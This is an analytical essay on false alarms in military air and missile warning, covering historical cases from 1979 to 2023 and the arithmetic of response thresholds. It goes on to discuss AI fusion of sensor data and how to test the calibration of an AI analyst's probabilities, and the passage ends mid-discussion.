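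Fighters then shot down three unidentified objects: one off Alaska on 10 February, one over Canada's Yukon on the 11th and one over Lake Huron on the 12th. Officials described the last shootdown in detail at a briefing that evening (U.S. Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). NORAD first picked up a radar contact about 70 miles north of the American border on the afternoon of the 11th. F-15s arrived shortly before dark but could not find the object, and the radar operators lost it. Overnight an intermittent contact appeared farther east and approached Wisconsin. It was probably the same object, though nobody had confirmed that. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, judged that it was not a military threat. A fighter destroyed it with a heat-seeking missile about 15 nautical miles east of Michigan's Upper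 Peninsula.

VanHerck could have fired on his own authority at anything that committed a hostile act, such as dropping a bomb, or showed hostile intent, such as manoeuvring to attack. The objects had done neither, so the decision went to President Biden. Dalton, the assistant defence secretary, said that officials had acted "out of an abundance of caution" because they could not establish what the objects were. A reporter asked why the air force had destroyed unknown objects within a day or so, after letting a known Chinese spy balloon reach the sea. Dalton answered that the balloon was 200 feet tall, which made it dangerous to bring down over people, and flew too high to endanger airliners. The new objects were much smaller and flew at heights where they might endanger airliners.

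On 16 February, Biden (2023) said in *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects* that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. He said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and attributed the rise in sightings partly to the radar changes. In an earlier briefing broadcast by CNN (2023), an official likewise said that people are more likely to find something when they set a radar to look for it.

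The three flags were almost certainly false alarms about foreign surveillance. But surveillance wasn't the only reason to shoot, since a balloon in an airliner's path is a hazard whoever owns it. The chance of escalation was also small, because the objects carried no crew and came down in remote places or over water. Still, the episode shows what can happen when an organisation lowers its threshold for flagging without having a separate threshold for responding. NORAD decided to look at slow objects before anyone had worked out what to do about the harmless ones. Biden later ordered "sharper rules" to distinguish objects that call for action from those that don't, but that distinction should have been settled before NORAD lowered its threshold.

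### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days before. Iranian commanders expected an American reply. According to World of Aviation, Iran raised its air-defence alert level at about 4 a.m. and required the military to authorise departures from Tehran. The military cleared Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 at 6:10 a.m. About five minutes after take-off, an air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guard shot down the Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board.

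Iranian investigators traced the mistake to the unit's radar. According to AINonline's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), nobody had corrected for the unit's recent move, so the radar showed the aircraft's direction wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran looked like a missile or a hostile aircraft flying towards the city. The operator needed confirmation from a coordination centre before firing but launched the first missile without it. A second missile followed, which investigators believed probably did not hit the plane, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*.

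Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, rejected the emphasis on one operator. *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by the government's Forensic Team, argued that the unit's superiors should have noticed so large an error. The team pointed out that nine other flights had left the same airport before PS752, and that on a misaligned radar they too would probably have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator would very likely have consulted the command about them. Iran's explanation was that the unit had been on standby for more than an hour, which the team did not find credible on a night of high alert. The team also noted that the military coordination centre had access to civilian radar and flight data for PS752.

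Weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed attack requires strong evidence here, even without any risk of a wider war. Suppose an incoming cruise missile would have killed 50 people and the operator could certainly have stopped it. With 176 people on an airliner, firing would reduce expected deaths only if the probability that the target was a missile exceeded 176/226, or 78 percent. The traffic that morning was reason for doubt, since every aircraft that had left the airport was harmless and no American missile had arrived. An operator who has spent the night waiting for an attack may give that expectation far more weight than the traffic.

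A higher threshold might not have saved the plane, however. The rule works only if p is accurate, and a person who trusts a misaligned radar may put p at 99 percent, above any threshold a commander would set. Enforcing the requirement for confirmation or keeping airliners on the ground during the alert would have protected the plane better. Closing the airspace would have removed most of the harmless tracks, along with the passengers a mistake could kill. Instead, the Iranian authorities raised the alert and let civilian flights continue.

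### The case for acting on any alarm

Some planners regard this arithmetic as dangerous, because a country may be destroyed while it waits for the probability of an attack to reach 50 or 90 percent. Stalin, for example, had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but, as Betts (1982) recounts in *Surprise Attack*, believed that he could avert it by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. In October 1973, Israel and the United States had a great deal of intelligence that an Arab attack was probable. Cohen and Davis (2012) blame the surprise on the assumption that Israel's military superiority would deter an attack. The Israeli army was too late in proposing to mobilise its reserves, partly because, according to Harkabi in *Interlude complacent alert*, it feared that full mobilisation would cause escalation. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues more generally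 that planners who count on unambiguous warning may not get it in time.

These cases give good reason to take defensive measures early. Calling up reserves may save an army, so B is large, and the cost rule gives a low threshold unless q is substantial. The cases also show how people can misuse the escalation term, qE, which applies only if the alarm is false. As evidence grows that an enemy has already decided to attack, leaders should therefore give less weight to the fear of provoking it, which Stalin apparently did not do.

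The argument is much weaker for a nuclear launch. A mistaken launch would cause the catastrophe that the warning system exists to prevent, so C is enormous too. B is only the damage that acting now rather than later would avert, and missiles already in flight will land whether or not the victim fires back. Suppose a mistaken launch does 1,000 units of harm. If a country's missiles would be lost on the ground, and launching them at once prevents 500 units, the threshold is 67 percent. If most of them are on submarines that would survive, and launching at once prevents only 10 units, the threshold is 99 percent.

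Schelling made this argument qualitatively. He wrote that if each side were confident its forces could survive an attack, neither would be much tempted to strike first or have much need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for strategic forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory".

Some states lack such forces. A state with a few missiles at known sites may lose them all by waiting, so for that state B is large. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states that doubt their ability to retaliate are also the most likely to accept risky automation. If they are right, the governments under most pressure to act fast may be using the systems whose warnings most need checking. A rival can benefit from leaving such a state's missiles less exposed.

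### Putting numbers on a war

Nobody can say what E is, and writing "100,000" in a formula makes a guess look like a measurement. But officials who choose a threshold are already comparing the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed attack. An official who sets the threshold at a probability of 10 percent is treating a mistaken alert as one ninth as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. Calculating that ratio from the threshold lets others see and dispute it.

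Officials can also avoid estimating q exactly by calculating its break-even value, the value at which responding and waiting are equally good. Rearranging the cost rule gives:

break-even q = [pB / (1 − p) − c] / E

With the values used above, an alarm that is 20 percent likely to be real justifies the response if q is below about 1 in 4,200. The limit rises to about 1 in 1,000 at 50 percent and about 1 in 110 at 90 percent. Judging whether an alert is more or less likely than 1 in 4,200 to start a war is still hard for experts, but it is easier than estimating the probability itself. The response is justified if their whole range of estimates lies below the break-even value, and unjustified if it all lies above.

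The range will often include the break-even value, and then the rule doesn't settle the decision. Doubling E also halves the break-even value, so the experts need a range for E as well, and they have to agree on whether to count the other country's dead. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find respectable numbers that produce it. Their colleagues can guard against this by fixing the ranges before a crisis. If the answer still depends on which end of the range is right, the commander has good reason to choose a response with a lower q or use the available minutes to get better evidence.

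## Confirming an alarm: the missile-warning near-misses

In missile warning, better evidence usually comes from a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. The United States built its warning system around such checks, and a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 tested them. Declassified papers now allow a fairly exact account, which differs in places from the famous versions.

### Two sensors and three conferences

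*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two senators for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the system. Infrared satellites detected a launch first, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Radars on the American coasts could detect a missile fired from a submarine within minutes, and radars farther north would detect intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) a few minutes later.

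Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors detecting different physical effects must confirm a missile warning. It works because what causes a false reading in one kind of sensor seldom causes one in the other. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can resemble a rocket flame in infrared, but it produces no radar echo.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a naval officer's thesis (Marsh, 1985), estimated that confirmation would come between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. The president would then have 14 to 21 minutes to decide if the missile was an ICBM, but three minutes at most, and possibly none, if it came from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore.

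Four command posts watched the data: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup centre in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and the newest coastal radars. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results to the other three posts.

Officers discussed an ambiguous signal in up to three stages. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the four posts. If the signal might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and some forces took first steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one. Marsh obtained the yearly counts from NORAD.

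| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Writers on nuclear risk often cite 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms between 1977 and 1984. The figure appears to come from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, which counted 20,784 false indications of attack in that period and found that just over 5 percent needed a second look. The table shows 999 possible-threat conferences in the first seven years, so the 1,152 figure is probably the same count with 1984 added. Calling them all false alarms is imprecise, because a real Soviet test launch could also prompt a conference. Marsh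 attributes the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it isn't evidence that the equipment was getting worse.

Only six of these events reached a threat assessment conference. One came on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

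### 9 November 1979: test data on live screens

Five weeks later, a full-scale Soviet attack appeared on the screens of all four command posts. It matched the pattern officers had trained for, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and missile silos. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, recounts that missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. At least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. But the radar sites told NORAD that they saw no attack.

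The screens had shown 1,400 missiles, and NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. They were defending their own performance, but the radar reports support their account.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output got onto the regular warning display. Nobody could explain how, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Wright repeats the popular version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, and UPI (2019) likewise describes a drill that the computers registered as an attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the story of the wrong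 tape a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the false alarms it built a test centre away from the live system, as GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* confirms.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on 14 November that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it at the time. Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert before the newspapers reported it.

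The best-known story about that day is probably misdated. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in 1996 that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November. But Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a history of nuclear accidents, puts the alarm at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which was mid-morning in Washington.

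The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the story better. It began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and a fault was filling the screens with numbers such as 200 and 2,020. Odom listened to that night's conference and called it "eerie", but that doesn't prove he rang Brzezinski three times. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story many years later, and it may combine events from more than one night.

### 15 March 1980: real missiles on an uncertain course

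On the evening of 14 March in Washington (15 March Greenwich time), Soviet forces launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Hart and Goldwater report that submarines fired four missiles for training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo written the next day, mentions two tracks. For one, the "fan" of places where the missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

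SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later, NORAD and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when the officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

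Confirming the launch with a second sensor could not have resolved this alarm, because the missiles were real. Satellites and radars can both detect a missile while its destination remains uncertain. The officers needed to track the missiles for longer to see where they were headed.

### June 1980: a faulty circuit

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a device that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began an investigation.

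The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. The sequence below combines Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), with a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, and seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
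| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; the display soon shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

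NORAD's screens never showed the false missiles, because their data arrived by a different route. When SAC telephoned, NORAD replied that it had no sign of a launch. It also had no way to see the messages it was sending to the other command posts. Officers at the command posts had reason to doubt the alarm because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each post was seeing something different. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes.

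The incident still took half an hour to end. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference automatically set off precautions, including the takeoff of a command aircraft. The officers seem to have had a well-rehearsed way to raise an alarm but no equally quick way to cancel one.

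Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and it recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the backup centre's showed 2,020. A program installed to catch the error failed to detect it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the duty officers held only a missile display conference, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

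Investigators blamed a 46-cent circuit, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again under test. NORAD removed missile counts from its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

### 26 September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

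Few Soviet documents about false alarms are public, so *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer processing satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellite command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the pictures from the satellite did not show a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

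Petrov could check the computer against the pictures, but they were not independent evidence because they also came from the satellites. Soviet radars were too far from the American missile fields to confirm a launch early. Petrov also relied on general knowledge. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and did not believe that the United States would start a war with "only five missiles". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* quotes that phrase from a later interview with him.

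The last argument was reasonable but risky. It could have led him to dismiss a small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership. It would also have made NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 more believable, because the screens showed an enormous attack.

Podvig doubts the legend that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He thinks the alarm went automatically all the way up to the General Staff, which was used to such alarms and would probably have recognised this one as false anyway. If the leadership had believed it, the most it would have done at that stage was issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig concludes that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated". His account of the procedure is persuasive, but with so few records open, the lack of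 evidence that senior officers believed the alarm is less reassuring.

The Soviet Union had a false alarm similar to NORAD's test-data alarm. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated attack from China set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. The warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

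### 25 January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

At about 06:24 UTC on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway towards the North Pole. It was much larger than earlier rockets from that site and rose to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

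President Boris Yeltsin said the following day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects the president to the military command, to confer during the incident. Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the next day. No account suggests that Russia's leaders issued the preliminary command.

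*False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) accepts that Yeltsin was involved but argues, based on the state of Russia's satellites, that the country's leaders had reliable information that no land-based American missiles were on their way. This information was useful but incomplete, because seeing no launches from silos in North Dakota could not rule out a launch from a submarine off Norway. Russian experts took the episode as proof that their system worked, while some Western analysts saw a possible failure of command and control.

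### How much a second sensor adds

Suppose the odds of an attack at a given moment are one to a million, and an alarm from either of two sensors is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as when there is none. One alarm raises the odds to one to a thousand. If the sensors' errors are independent, an alarm from the other sensor multiplies the odds by another thousand, which makes the probability of an attack 50 percent.

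Now suppose that 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault that also corrupts the second sensor, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Out of 100,000 false alarms from the first sensor, independent errors would cause the second to give a false alarm too about 100 times. The shared fault adds 1,000 cases, for a total of about 1,100. The second alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 91, and the probability of an attack after both alarms is about 8 percent.

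| Sensors that raise the alarm | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| One | 0.1% |
| Two, fully independent | 50% |
| Two, with 0.1% of the first one's false alarms corrupting the second | 33% |
| Two, with 1% of the first one's false alarms corrupting the second | 8% |
| Three, with that 1% corrupting both of the others | 9% |

Adding a third sensor that is exposed to the same fault, or perfecting the second one, achieves almost nothing, because either change leaves the probability at about 9 percent. Reducing the shared fault from 1 percent to 0.1 percent helps far more.

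Marsh's estimate of the risk of accidental war depends on the same assumption, that false alarms are independent. With one false alarm a year on average, she calculated that two would fall within 27 minutes of each other by chance about once in 19,467 years, close enough to overlap while crews carried out a launch order. She thought the true interval would be longer. But if 1 percent of false alarms affect both kinds of sensor at once, a double alarm can be expected about once a century. A double alarm wouldn't necessarily lead to war, since the president might still decide not to fire, but her estimate is reassuring almost entirely because it assumes independence.

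In November 1979 the four screens agreed because they were all displaying the same bad data, so an officer would have been wrong to count them as four separate confirmations. The June 1980 fault was easier to recognise because it sent a different number to each post.

A second sensor is often most valuable when it detects nothing. Suppose radars miss 1 percent of real attacks. If a satellite alarm has raised the odds of an attack to 1 to 1,000 and the radars then detect nothing, the odds fall to about 1 to 100,000. In a severe crisis, though, the odds before the alarm might be 1 to 100. The satellite alarm would raise the probability of an attack to 91 percent, and the lack of a radar detection would reduce it only to about 9 percent. Under the cost rule, that might still justify getting bombers off the ground. The lack of a detection is also evidence against an attack only once the missiles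 should have come within the radars' view.

### Close calls, or checks that worked?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The machines had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, goes further and calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". He points out that no missile attack conference had ever taken place and that the United States requires dual phenomenology before treating a warning as confirmed.

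In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden takes nearly the opposite view, counting two occasions on each side when missile crews came close to launching. That is hard to reconcile with the documents on the June 1980 alarm. Bomber crews started their engines, which is far short of being ordered to attack, and officers had strong reasons to doubt the alarm within minutes.

A better argument is that the circumstances were favorable. Wright notes that tensions were fairly low in November 1979, weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that a communications failure or an unrelated missile launch would have made the alarm much more serious. Sagan makes a similar point about Soviet missile tests. The conference counts give a rough idea of the odds of such a coincidence. In 1980 there were 149 conferences about possible threats, so if they came at random, the chance that one would begin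 during the 32 minutes of the 3 June alarm was about 1 percent. The chance of at least one such overlap grows over decades of incidents.

No missile attack conference was convened, which is good evidence that no American president came close to ordering a launch because of these alarms. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would have behaved if the radars had seemed to agree with the satellites. None of the false alarms tested that, because a good check was available in every case. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that began with stray false data. Brown, who told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real alarm.

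The absence of a mistaken nuclear launch so far is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If each of the six threat assessment conferences had a one-in-three chance of leading to a missile attack conference, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that none of them did. American missile-warning radars have operated since about 1960 without a mistaken nuclear launch by any country. By the arithmetic used earlier for random searches, that record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 4.5 percent a year. That risk would make a mistaken launch about 90 percent likely over fifty years. The record is also biased, because few people would be left to study it if one of these alarms had led to a large nuclear war.

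Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that Cold War proxy conflicts always carried a high risk of war between the great powers, and that none led to one because leaders managed the risk successfully, though sometimes only barely. They attribute that success partly to leaders having hours to decide. Missile-warning officers had minutes, so they lacked that safeguard.

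In November 1979 and June 1980, people could check the alarm against evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Petrov had less evidence of this kind and relied more on judgment. Together, the cases seem to show that the checks worked but that their independence was partly luck, since it was only by chance that the June fault sent different numbers to different posts.

### Combining the sensors with AI

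AI could help with the sorting done in those thousands of conferences. A program can compare a satellite reading with years of recorded launches, test flights and reflections faster than any duty officer, and it may detect a weak signal that appears in several sensors at once. With fewer needless conferences, officers would have more time for the few important ones.

Combining all the feeds into a single threat score, known as fusion, is dangerous. If a program treats two sensors as independent when 1 percent of one sensor's false alarms corrupt the other, it will report a 50 percent chance of attack when the correct figure is 8 percent. The single score also hides disagreement between the sensors, which was the most useful clue in June 1980. An officer who saw only a 50 percent probability of attack would not know that the radars had detected nothing.

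Engineers have no real attack to train a program on, so they must use simulated ones. If somebody then loads a simulation into the live system by accident, as in November 1979, the program may find that it closely matches the attacks it was trained on. Running a second AI model on the same feed doesn't help much, because it may make the same mistake, especially if it learned from the same simulations.

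Engineers can reduce these risks without giving up fusion. They can load exercise data and faulty messages into a copy of the system, count how often several feeds go wrong together, and use that rate to calculate the combined score. The display can show each sensor's reading next to that score, including sensors that should have detected something by now but have not. Officers also need a way to contact the sensor sites without using the fusion software, like the calls to the radar sites in 1979. If they cannot get through, the program should cap the combined score at the level that the rate of shared faults allows.

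American commanders have mostly described AI as a way to handle warning data while people make the decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should help leaders decide faster but must not make nuclear decisions for them. NORAD's Pathfinder project has used machine learning to combine data from air-defence radars that had previously fed separate systems. The United States is also adding low-orbit infrared satellites to track missiles, and these will produce far more data than officers can examine unaided. Keeping a person in charge of the decision is sensible, but a score can still mislead that person.

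China may depend more heavily on software. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, assesses that China probably lacks dual phenomenology and is looking to data fusion and AI instead. These can extract more information from existing sensors. For instance, comparing satellite views of the same spot from different angles might expose a reflection like the one that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. But software can't produce a radar echo from infrared data, and its errors can affect every reading it processes. If Jamestown is right, Chinese officers would have less independent evidence to contradict a false alarm, and they could mistake a precautionary dispersal of American bombers for the confirmation they lacked.

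## Testing whether an AI analyst's probabilities can be trusted

An AI analyst mostly reads text and often states its conclusion in words, such as "the cargo is likely to include centrifuge parts". But a commander needs a numerical probability to use the cost rule, and an inaccurate one can lead to the wrong decision. Whoever runs an AI analyst therefore has to know how it produces its probabilities and how well calibrated they are.

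### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from the model is to ask for a number between 0 and 100. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, so the number may reflect careful reasoning about the evidence, or only the kind of number people tend to write in such reports.

Engineers can also read the model's token probabilities, which are the probabilities it gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" might be 83 percent. That is the chance that the model will write "yes", and it can change when somebody rewords the question.

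A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If it identifies the cargo as weapons parts in 15 of 20 answers, the result is 75 percent. This measures how stable the model's answer is, so a model that misreads the same line of a manifest the same way every time will get 100 percent.

Finally, software can convert the model's hedging words into numbers, for example by counting "probably" as 70 percent. This measures the model's choice of words, and it works only if the model uses each word consistently.

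### Doubt about the document and doubt about the world

Suppose a manifest contains a term that could mean either a uranium centrifuge or a dairy separator, and the model assigns a 60 percent probability to the centrifuge. The chance that the buyer is a weapons programme is 30 percent if the item is a centrifuge and 1 percent if it is a dairy separator. The overall probability that the buyer is a weapons programme is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 1, or about 18 percent.

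A translator might settle the meaning of the term in ten minutes, which would move the probability to 30 percent or 1 percent. Identifying the buyer could take weeks. An officer who receives only "18 percent" can't tell that calling a translator would be worthwhile. The remedy is to ask the model separately what the document says and what would follow if that reading were right.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small model that takes another model's forecast and produces a curve over possible probabilities instead of a single figure. A narrow curve around 20 percent means the estimate is firm, while a wide one means more information could easily change it. The small model is trained on human forecasts as well as outcomes, because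 how much people disagree is a clue to how uncertain a question is.

### Scoring ten forecasts

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes. A real threat counts as 1 and a harmless case as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Suppose an AI analyst has assessed ten ships, and inspectors have since searched them all.

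| Stated probability of contraband | Ships | Ships with contraband | Share with contraband | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.03 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.02 |

The Brier score is 2.02 divided by 10, or 0.202. A forecaster who knew only that four ships in ten carried contraband, and answered 40 percent every time, would score 0.24, so the AI analyst did somewhat better.

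A reliability diagram shows which stated probabilities are too high or too low. It plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of real threats on the vertical axis, so a well-calibrated forecaster's points fall along the diagonal. The points for 90 and 70 percent lie below the diagonal because the analyst overestimated those threats, and the point for 30 percent lies above it because the analyst underestimated them. But ten ships are far too few to establish how well calibrated the analyst is. If a perfectly calibrated analyst rated three ships at 90 percent, the chance that at least one of them was not a threat would still be more than a quarter.

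Researchers often summarize the diagram with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated and actual shares, weighted by the number of forecasts. For the ten ships it is 0.18. The forecaster who always answered 40 percent would have an error of zero but would not help anyone choose which ship to search. A good test therefore also measures how well the probabilities separate threats from harmless cases. One such measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

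Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used both measures to compare ways of getting a probability from a model. They tested GPT-5-mini on a set of hard factual questions. The most natural method, converting the model's ordinary hedging words into numbers, had the worst calibration, with an error of 0.48. The error was 0.34 when they first told the model to hedge if unsure, 0.29 when they asked it for a number, and 0.26 when they compared the meanings of repeated answers. But asking for a number separated right answers from wrong ones better than comparing repeated answers did, with an area of 0.81 against 0.73.

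### Errors that an average hides

Commanders are most likely to take a drastic step, or to stand down completely, when a probability is close to 0 or 100 percent. The Brier score is least sensitive to some of the errors that matter at these extremes. The blogger accelxr notes in *Automated Oracle* that a forecaster gets less credit for being right about 1 percent risks than for being slightly better on questions where the odds are nearly even. The table compares the Brier score with the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

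| Stated probability | True rate | Added to the Brier score | Added to the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |

The mistake at 50 percent is the worst of the three by the Brier score, but the other two can matter more in practice. An officer whose threshold is 2 percent would ignore every threat rated at 1 percent, even though the true figure of 5 percent justifies a response. A commander who acts only at 99 percent would be wrong one time in ten instead of one in a hundred. The log score ranks these errors more sensibly, but a few surprising outcomes can strongly affect it, so it needs many cases to be reliable.

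Probabilities can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities matched the outcomes well overall but were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, likewise found that calibration on the prediction market Kalshi varied with the subject and with how far ahead people were forecasting. These were mostly human judgments, but the same statistical problem applies to an AI analyst, which might be well calibrated on shipping but poorly calibrated on missiles.

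Testers should therefore score each subject separately, and score extreme forecasts separately from the rest. This can leave few forecasts in each group, which makes errors harder to detect. If an analyst rates 100 events at 1 percent each, the chance that none is a real threat is 37 percent when the rating is right and still 13 percent when the true rate is 2 percent.

### Whether "likely" tracks anything inside the model

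Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. They averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given phrase, such as "it is likely", and checked whether the average held for new questions.

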